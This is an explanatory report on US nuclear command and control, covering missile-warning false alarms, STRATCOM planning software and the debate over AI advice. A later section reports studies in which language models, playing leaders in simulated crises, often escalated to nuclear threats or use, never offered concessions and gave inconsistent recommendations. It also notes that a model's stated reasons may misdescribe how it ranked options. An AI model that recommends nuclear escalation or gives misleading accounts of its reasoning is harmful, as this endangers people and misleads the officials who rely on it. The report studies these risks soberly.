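A missile's flight time sets a deadline for the President only if the United States wants to launch its own missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive, an option called launch under attack. Its purpose is to keep the ICBMs from being destroyed in their silos, which are fixed targets. Bombers can take off on a warning and return if it proves false, and submarines at sea are hard to find. ICBMs create the most pressure for a quick decision, but they cannot be recalled if the warning turns out to be false.

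During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" identically, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In Marsh's usage, however, launch on warning could follow a low-confidence report from one kind of sensor, while launch under attack required high confidence and reports from two kinds of sensor.

The option entered the US war plan in the late 1970s. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, supported it as a deterrent because it meant Soviet planners could not count on destroying US missiles in their silos. Odom wanted it cancelled. He argued in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the ICBMs were under attack, and that American missiles launched in reply would hit empty silos. Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, had opposed the idea. By one witness's account, he said the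 country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to buy 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive.

Under President Reagan's compromise policy, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would use it. Later presidents kept the option, which a critic challenged in court. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review defended prompt launch on the grounds that it "maximizes decision time", in a passage reprinted in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*. Missiles that can launch quickly do let the President wait longer before ordering a launch, but a President who is prepared to lose the silos and retaliate with submarines doesn't face that deadline. The pressure to decide quickly therefore depends partly on how much confidence the President has in the forces that would survive.

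### What a second kind of sensor adds

The main protection against acting on a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which usually means checking that satellite and radar data agree. Solar glare can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but it does not return a radar echo.

Some invented numbers show how much this can help. Suppose that there is a one in a million chance of an attack on any given day, and that a sensor catches 99 percent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

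(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. The sensor is very good, yet about 999 in every 1,000 of its alarms are false, because attacks are so much rarer than errors.

Now add a second sensor that is just as good. Over a billion days, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the alarms would divide like this:

| Invented example | Attacks that trigger the alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
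|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 980 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two sensors, shared fault | 980 | about 100,000 | about 1% |

In the last row, a shared fault makes the second sensor wrongly agree with the first 10 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. On the screen, this looks the same as confirmation by an independent sensor. The officer could not tell a 1 percent chance of attack from a 50 percent chance without knowing how the two sensors can fail together.

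The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before it sounded. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, a single alarm would imply about a 50 percent chance of attack. It makes sense for officers to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but they have to guess how much more seriously because nobody can measure the daily chance of nuclear attack.

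Requiring sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. In the example, a single sensor misses 1 percent of attacks, and a rule that both must agree misses about 2 percent. War on the Rocks describes the same trade-off in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The more sensors the software requires to agree, the more likely a real explosion is to go unreported, which insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome".

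A second sensor can confirm that a missile exists, but it cannot establish why someone launched it. The Soviet missiles of March 1980 were real, and a radar would have correctly confirmed them, but whether they were a threat depended on where they were going and what the Soviet Union was doing at the time. Agahi (2026) makes a similar point in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, that an AI system may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context needed to recognize a threat.

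### How shared software can undo the check

Marsh estimated how often two sensor systems would raise false alarms together. She assumed one false alarm a year across both systems, with each alarm independent of the others. For an ICBM, she estimated that the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first to leave time for a launch. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. This means one double alarm in roughly 19,000 years, compared with one single false alarm every year. She concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable if policy required alarms from both kinds of sensor, and much more likely if it required an alarm from only one.

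That reassurance depends almost entirely on the assumption that false alarms are independent. With one false alarm a year and the invented one-in-ten chance of a shared fault, a double alarm would come about once a decade. RAND, a research organization, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, so Marsh's figure is better read as an illustration than as an official estimate.

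Two sensors can share a fault even if their hardware has nothing in common. One program may process the data from both, as the new ground software could. Both sensors may depend on the same list of known satellites, or receive the same test data by mistake. Machine learning models trained on the same past launches could also misread the same unfamiliar event.

Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. She also suggests that AI could spot a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. That would strengthen the check, as long as the fault detector did not also alter the readings it was checking. But if a model uses the satellite's report to decide which radar echoes to keep, the radar's agreement with the satellite is not fully independent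 evidence.

### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack, which also appeared at SAC, the Pentagon and the alternate command center (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). It looked like a plausible attempt to destroy command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles, and NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion.

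The false data came from NORAD's computer, which supplied the other posts, so the same warning appeared at all four centers. Wright notes that it therefore did not seem to be a local glitch, but the four displays were not independent evidence.

NORAD quickly alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The President's emergency airborne command post also took off, without the President or the defense secretary on board. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while the Archive refers more cautiously to "alert actions" by those forces.

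Staff found the error by checking the sensors. When NORAD contacted the sites, their displays showed no sign of a launch, according to Marsh. The missiles appeared only in the output of the computer that was supposed to summarize the sensor data.

According to Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. In 2012 the Archive placed these calls in November 1979, but Kimball puts them on June 3, 1980. Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits November, but the hour fits June better. On either date, his account is consistent with other evidence that the alarm ended when people checked other sensors and found no launches.

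NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this had happened. Press reports said that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger." Carter's officials sent a dismissive reply, but Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote privately that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD could not control how the Soviets interpreted the American response to a false alarm. American officers could call their aircraft back once they knew the alarm was false, but Soviet officers might see only aircraft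 taking off.

### June 1980: a failed chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered the alert bomber and tanker crews to go to their planes and start their engines.

The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon SAC's display showed Soviet ICBMs, and later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, and the four posts tried to find out where the data were coming from.

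Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles and the launches on the screens followed no sensible sequence. The posts were also receiving significantly different reports, with numbers that changed apparently at random.

The warning satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four posts, as well as through NORAD, so SAC could compare NORAD's version of an attack with the original data. All the false missile reports came over the circuit from NORAD, not from the sensors.

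The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, even though everyone already believed the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, this was a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically triggered other preparations. The Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready to leave, and took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack. The emergency command post near Washington taxied into position but stayed on the ground.

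Over the next few days, NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and SAC and the Pentagon again received reports of ICBMs. Some SAC crews started their engines again. Accounts differ on how far this second alarm escalated. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists it as a threat assessment conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, puts it below that level, and both the Senate report and Marsh's yearly count support the memo.

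The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously, even when nothing was happening, so each post could tell its line was working. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200". Because the format was the same, this error turned a routine line check into a report of an attack.

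Even tracing the fault to the chip took time. Brown told Carter in June that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. Engineers later concluded that the chip was at fault, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of its failure.

### What the inquiries concluded and changed

Hart and Goldwater found that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. They defended SAC's decision to start the engines, because bombers have only a few minutes to escape a real attack and starting the engines does not commit anyone to a strike. In 1985, however, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both assessments can be right, since aircraft had started engines or taken off because of false data, but many further decisions lay between that and a nuclear strike.

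In response to the November alarm, NORAD spent $16 million to move software development and testing to a separate building with its own computers. Test data could then no longer reach the live system, which GAO expected to prevent that type of false alarm. The move did not repair a known defect, since nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

In response to the June alarms, NORAD replaced the imitation attack warnings with ordinary line-test messages and added software to check each outgoing message against the data used to produce it. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it previously had no way of seeing. An alarm now sounded in its command post if a real warning went out, and NORAD's commander had to release all outgoing warnings. Before this change, faulty numbers had gone out without human review.

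SAC also changed its instructions. Before June, its duty officer had to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. According to a June 1980 document published by the National Security Archive, for a time the command centers also kept a secure telephone line open beside the data links, under a special watch condition called Voice Tell. Staff could use the line to override a false report from a computer that was still running, which was not the purpose of the voice tell of 2011.

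In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* recorded that false reports were still occurring after NORAD's repairs. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alerts.

### People, procedures or independent sensors?

Brown said that people had kept the machines' mistakes from becoming dangerous. In a memo quoted by Time, he warned Carter that the automated parts of the system might produce misleading indications, but said there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable action because of them. Hart and Goldwater likewise wrote that the electronic part of the system had failed and "the human part correctly evaluated it".

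The events of June give this considerable support. Officers called one another, compared their displays and noticed that the supposed attack made no sense. They showed little automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

But the officers had other evidence only because engineers had given them a separate path to the sensors. November was the harder case because the simulated attack was realistic and the command posts' screens agreed, so two of the three clues that helped in June were missing. That left the sensors, which contradicted the computer. If the test data had also entered the sensors' own displays, it is difficult to see how the staff could have ruled out an attack in eight minutes.

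The procedures have had mixed results. Staff had to call the sites and confer before going further, and the June 1980 document credits them with following "established directives". But the procedures also required SAC to start engines on any indication of attack, and they led the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft after the alarm was over.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is skeptical of Brown's confidence for another reason. He argues that if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of these alarms, or if relations had been worse, officials might have launched bombers or done something more dangerous. He also objects to blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape for weaknesses in the design of the whole system, and the way NORAD formatted its messages supports that objection. His first argument is harder to prove because it concerns what might have happened, but the invented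 numbers above lend it support, since an alarm that is almost certainly false on a quiet day can have an even chance of being real in a crisis.

A more basic limitation of the record is that every alarm was false, so an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data like June's. They noticed "an air of confusion" even after the staff had decided that the data were wrong. War on the Rocks recalls that in 1941 radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft and were told that the planes were friendly. The article warns that watch officers who consider a surprise attack unlikely will tend to look for harmless explanations.

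The best-supported explanation is that people made the right call because they had independent data and enough time to consult them. A single submarine-launched missile might not have left them enough time. On Marsh's timetable, such a missile hits ten minutes after a satellite detects it, so an eight-minute check would end two minutes before impact, too late to launch the ICBMs.

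## Preparing plans and advice for the President

A President who decided that an attack was real would choose among options that STRATCOM had largely prepared in advance. Software helps planners build those options, keep them current and present them to leaders, so it can influence the decision long before the President makes it.

### From guidance to an option

The President first issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons are for and what the war plan should achieve. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn that guidance into more detailed instructions. STRATCOM's planners then choose targets that serve those aims, assign weapons to them, work out the timing and estimate the damage. They arrange the results into options of different sizes and purposes, so a President can pick one without going through individual targets. The military calls this deliberate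 planning. In crisis planning, staff change an option or build a new one while events are under way.

The main software for both kinds of planning has been the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN). It consisted of 17 applications from five contractors, which had to work together to develop options for national leaders, according to Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software*, an Air Force article from before October 2018. Its two subsystems were the Mission Planning and Analysis System and the Global Adaptive Planning Collaborative Information Environment (Welsh, *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, 2014). U.S. Air Force budget papers put research and development on ISPAN at more than $280 million through fiscal year 2018. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) projected another $156.5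 million through 2024 for a further upgrade.

Defense Daily's *USAF May Recompete Software Applications for STRATCOM System* describes the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System (SMPES) as a follow-on to that upgrade. SMPES merges six programs that the Air Force used to manage separately. The table draws on *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, the data company HigherGov's summary of the Air Force's budget request for fiscal year 2026.

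| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| Mission Planning and Analysis System | Planners use it to develop nuclear and conventional attack options |
| Global Adaptive Planning Collaborative Information Environment | Commands use this web application to coordinate plans, with maps and timelines |
| Nuclear Planning and Execution System | Staff at fixed and mobile sites use it to adapt and execute plans in real time |
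| Force Status Readiness | Monitors missiles, aircraft, submarines and key personnel |
| Force Survivability Analysis and Management | Analyzes threats to the forces and their vulnerabilities |
| Decision Support System for national leaders | Gathers information and shows response options on a mobile display |

These functions suggest how an option would reach the President in a crisis. Planners would take an option from the planning system and check it against the current state of the forces. Other commands would comment on it, and it would then appear on a display during a conference. A mistake early in this sequence could be hard to see at the end. For example, if the status software wrongly listed a submarine as unavailable, planners might drop an option that depended on it, and the President would see a shorter list with no sign that anything was missing.

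Public descriptions give the software's name and purposes but not how work is divided between it and the planners. They don't specify whether a planner must approve the removal of an option, or what the display would show if new status data failed to arrive. Continuing to show an outdated option could be more dangerous than showing a blank screen, because the option would look usable.

HigherGov lists $69.4 million for SMPES in fiscal year 2025 and a request for $75.2 million in 2026, when developers were still adding weapon types to the first usable release. The summary does not mention AI. Software with fixed rules can keep databases, calculate flight times and draw maps, so a large modern planning system need not use machine learning.

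### What STRATCOM says it does with AI

In a March 2026 statement, STRATCOM called AI integral to its mission and said AI would not replace human decision-making. Officers who have given more detail have mostly described what they would like AI to do.

General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, discussed AI in two speeches in late 2024, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). In October he said that STRATCOM was developing AI decision support tools that people would lead. In November he promised that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He wanted AI to help with intelligence products and with tracking the status of his forces. He added that if a President asked for something new, he would rather offer options in a couple of minutes than in a couple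 of hours.

Cotton's example fits a slow crisis better than a missile attack. On Marsh's timetable, an option that took two hours to prepare would come too late in a missile attack, and the President would have to rely on existing ones. Faster drafting would help most when the President had hours or days and wanted an option the existing plan did not contain.

At an Air Force conference in 2025, officers described other uses for AI. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers and ICBMs, wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure path for a message. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using it to predict maintenance problems and spot trends in cyber threats. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force assured the audience that the President would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

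At an intelligence conference in August 2026, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, said that AI could help spot patterns that leaders had missed and flag signs of change long before a human analyst would (GovCIO Media, *Stratcom Commander*). But he also said that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology, because programs often fail to mature and agencies keep intelligence data to themselves. Researchers from the Institute for Security and Technology attended STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium that summer to discuss their findings on AI in nuclear command with practitioners (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

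Outside observers also describe limited adoption. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some of them, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Scharre and Depp also welcomed China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 that people must control nuclear weapons, a step they had called for.

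The table separates work that somebody has reported from hopes for the future.

| Task for AI | Who described it | Status as described |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattack | Scharre and Depp, June 2026 | Under way |
| Decision support tools led by people | Cotton, October 2024 | In development |
| Faster intelligence products and force status reports | Cotton, November 2024 | Aspiration |
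| Choosing the safest path for a message | Neuman, 2025 | Aspiration |
| Predicting maintenance problems | Rose, 2025 | Aspiration |
| Spotting missed patterns and early signs of change | Correll, August 2026 | Aspiration |

Of the examples on this list, Cotton's tools in development come closest to a trial, and he gave no results. "Integral to the mission" is therefore a stronger description than the public examples support, although classified work could justify it.

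AI might also influence the advice the President receives even if no one sets out to build nuclear AI. The Pentagon is adopting AI fastest in intelligence analysis and planning, and STRATCOM's staff do both. For example, an analyst might use a general-purpose AI tool to summarize reports on an adversary's forces, and that summary could end up in a briefing. A policy that covered only systems labeled "nuclear" would not apply to that tool.

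### How advice can narrow a free choice

The President is in the loop for a nuclear strike only at the last step, after other people and their software have selected which facts to report, which options to include and what order to list them in.

Suppose staff could prepare 20 responses to a crisis. Software scores each one by the share of the enemy's missiles it would probably destroy, and displays the top three. Waiting an hour for better information and telephoning the other leader destroy no missiles, so both score zero and never appear. The President is free to choose, but only among strikes. The software has worked as designed, and an officer who checked the three options for errors would find none. To notice the problem, the officer would have to look at the 17 missing options or question the scoring rule.

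Human staffs also narrow a President's choices, and did so long before computers. Unlike a fixed scoring rule, though, an adviser can answer when the President asks what was left out, and may remember arguing about it. A language model will readily generate reasons for its ranking, but they may not accurately describe how it produced that ranking.

Shared software can also make advisers agree for the wrong reason. If STRATCOM's commander, the Chairman and the Secretary of Defense all rely on the same summary, their matching recommendations may not be independent, and an error in the summary could mislead all three. Two sensors with a shared fault can falsely confirm each other in the same way.

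Neuman argued at the 2025 conference that a person had to be in the loop because AI is only as good as its data, and corrupted data could make its output impossible to verify. His conclusion is sensible, but a person who sees only the output can't verify it either. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's officers caught NORAD's false reports because they had another path to the sensors. An adviser checking an AI summary would need something similar, such as the original reports and the full list of options.

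TWZ summarizes the officers' position as keeping people "in or at least on the loop". The difference between "in" and "on" could matter a lot for advice, because staff who are only on the loop might be too busy in a crisis to read a summary in time to stop it.

### What experiments show about people and machine advice

Automation bias comes in two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification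 and shot the plane down.

The best comparison of soldiers and civilians comes from an aircraft identification task. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. After practicing, each participant used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft.

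After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

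Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages understate the danger of bad advice, because they include trials with good advice, which made up about half the total. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent and 15.0 to 21.3 percent, do not overlap.

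Another figure from the experiment is easy to misread. The researchers coded about 45 percent of trials in both groups as algorithm aversion, meaning that the participant did not switch to correct advice. They concluded that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But only about half of all trials had correct advice, so the rate among those trials would be

45% ÷ 50% = 90%

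Rejection on that scale is hard to believe. The count probably includes many participants who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

The difference between cadets and civilians looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the civilians. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, though no adjustment can fully separate the effect of training from other differences between the groups. The civilians had also taken part three years before the cadets, when AI tools were less widespread.

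Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Civilians in the comparison group responded about equally to both descriptions of the adviser's testing. The cadets' response is reasonable if the adviser really has been tested extensively, but that would be hard to achieve for a nuclear planning tool, which engineers could test only in exercises.

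Knowledge of AI may not steadily reduce automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's original nine-country survey (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, and over-reliance leveled off among the best informed. A short introductory course could therefore increase over-reliance among staff if it gave them confidence without much understanding.

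A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a tool perform well in a hundred exercises has learned to trust it, and its first serious failure might come in a real crisis.

These experiments probably understate automation bias in nuclear advice, because participants gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas a staff officer with a planning tool may see the machine's ranking first. Participants could also check a wing shape by looking at it, but nobody can check a forecast of how an adversary would respond to a strike. The West Point experiment also did not test errors of omission, such as overlooking an option that the software left off a list. However, STRATCOM's senior staff have far more experience than cadets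 and work in teams, where colleagues may catch an individual's mistakes.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also tested language models without human players, setting three against one another in 21 simulated crises between nuclear-armed states. Each model played a state's leader. Each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

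The models escalated often. Each of them played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or a higher level | Reached strategic nuclear threats or a higher level | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases: Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2's two cases came from simulated accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. The first column may also include games in which a model went straight to a strategic threat without using a weapon, because the threat ranks higher on Payne's scale.

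None of the models chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action that any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. When the models reduced tension, they did so by using less force.

Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal for GPT-5.2. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all its open-ended games and won 75 percent of those with deadlines. This would be a worrying trait in an adviser, because a real warning would come with a deadline. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

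*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests much the same thing in a simpler and more repeatable way. It uses 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the leader's country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

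The models recommended using a nuclear weapon in under 2 percent of escalation responses, but nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Across all models, the rate was 31 percent when North Korea was making the decision and 10 percent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some differences may be appropriate.

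Inconsistency may be the most important result for anyone who wants advice from such a model. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would see a single confident answer and could not tell that asking again might produce a different one.

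Some of this inconsistency comes from the test, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and used a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers. A STRATCOM tool could use a less random setting, which would make its answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also the one that most often recommended using a nuclear weapon.

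At first sight the two studies disagree, since nuclear use was common in one and rare in the other. Part of the difference is in the counting. Payne counted whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

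1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

That is still far below the 64 to 86 percent in Payne's results. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting and the choice of models. In his games, models faced an opponent who also escalated, remembered earlier betrayals and could lose. They also had many more violent actions to choose from.

Neither study shows how STRATCOM's own tools would behave. No public record shows that STRATCOM uses any of these models to draft nuclear options, and a working tool would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs separate testing. Their study included no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than experienced officers. Both studies also left out the staff who would receive the advice, whose response affects how much harm it does. Staff could reject a recommended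 nuclear threat, which would then do little harm, or misunderstand a cautious model's advice and be misled.

The benchmark offers some evidence on the effect of a fixed list of options. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. The models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, often to combine options or attach conditions to them. Reviewers could match most of the proposals to an option on the original list, but that list had given the models no way to state their conditions. A President choosing from a display might have the same problem.

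### The argument over AI advice

Supporters and critics largely agree that a person should make the final decision, and disagree mainly about how much AI should do before then. John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, wants authority to order and execute a nuclear launch to remain solely with human leaders. He is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports wider use of AI but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably outweigh the benefits.

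The most common argument for automating this work is that it saves time. Neuman expects future systems to carry so much data that people will need AI to process it at all, and Cotton complained of terabytes that his command would otherwise throw away. Staff could use the time saved on sorting data to think, or they could answer sooner. Suppose that of the two hours in Cotton's example, staff spend 100 minutes finding data and making calculations and 20 minutes checking the result. If software did the first part instantly, checking would still take 20 minutes. To give the President an answer in two minutes, the staff would have to skip most of the checking.

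Correll hopes AI will catch signals that people miss. This is plausible because software does not get tired and can read far more than an analyst. The value of such a tool depends on how many false leads it produces. As with missile warning, most alarms about such a rare event would be false, and staff who had to investigate dozens a day could miss the important one. A tool that flagged unusual activity for analysts to examine would be useful even if it made many errors, but it would be much more dangerous if its flags went straight into a briefing for the President.

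Peters wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand escalation pathways, or the ways a crisis could grow worse. This may be the best use for them. A model that gives different answers each time is a poor source of a single recommendation, but the variety could help planners who want a long list of possibilities. In an exercise, they would also have time to discard the bad ones. But planners would have to supply some of the peaceful possibilities themselves, judging by Payne's games, in which the models made no concessions.

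Critics worry that an adviser who cannot explain how a system ranked the options will be unable to defend the ranking when the President asks. They also worry about false confidence, because a display that gives an option an 85 percent chance of success looks more certain than an officer who says it will probably work, even if nobody has been able to test the number. Speed makes both problems worse by leaving less time for questions. The Texas National Security Review article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists machine miscalculation, accidents and the bypassing of human checks on escalation among the risks. It also suggests that automation bias may decline with experience, and that AI's effect on stability will depend mainly on whether a country's forces could survive an attack and retaliate.

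The case for using AI to search, sort and suggest is stronger than the case for letting it rank the final options, because people can still compare a suggestion with other evidence, while a ranking may arrive when nobody has time to do so. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective protections against automation bias made users check a machine's output independently. At STRATCOM, planners could write down their own short list before opening the software's, though this would take some of the time the software was supposed to save.

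## Sending the order and launching

After the President chooses an option, the order must reach crews who may be underground, at sea or in the air. They cannot see or question the President, so they rely on codes to tell a real order from a false one.

### From the President to the message

When a warning arrives, officials first discuss it in an emergency conference. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, the officer in charge of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon opens a separate "nuclear decision conference" if the President wants to consider nuclear options. The President selects an option there, and the staff confirm who gave the order and pass it on.

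General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that the Chairman joins this conference to help authenticate the order and ensure the President is fully informed. He described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). This helps explain why, in the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* (2015), the President's order goes "via" the Chairman to the combatant commanders. The Chairman passes the order along and has no power to approve or block it. The LeMay Center, which writes Air Force doctrine, released a new edition of this doctrine in August 2025.

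A military aide stays close to the President with a briefcase known as the football, which holds the prepared options and secure communications equipment. President Carter complained that the options were too dense for a quick decision, so planners simplified them into what a former aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu".

The President also has a card, nicknamed the biscuit, with an identification code. The card proves to the command center that the person giving the order is the President. People often call it "the nuclear codes", but it does not unlock or launch anything.

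The center's staff then turn the order into an Emergency Action Message (EAM). The message identifies the chosen plan and launch time and carries the codes crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates the staff could send it within a minute of hearing the President's decision.

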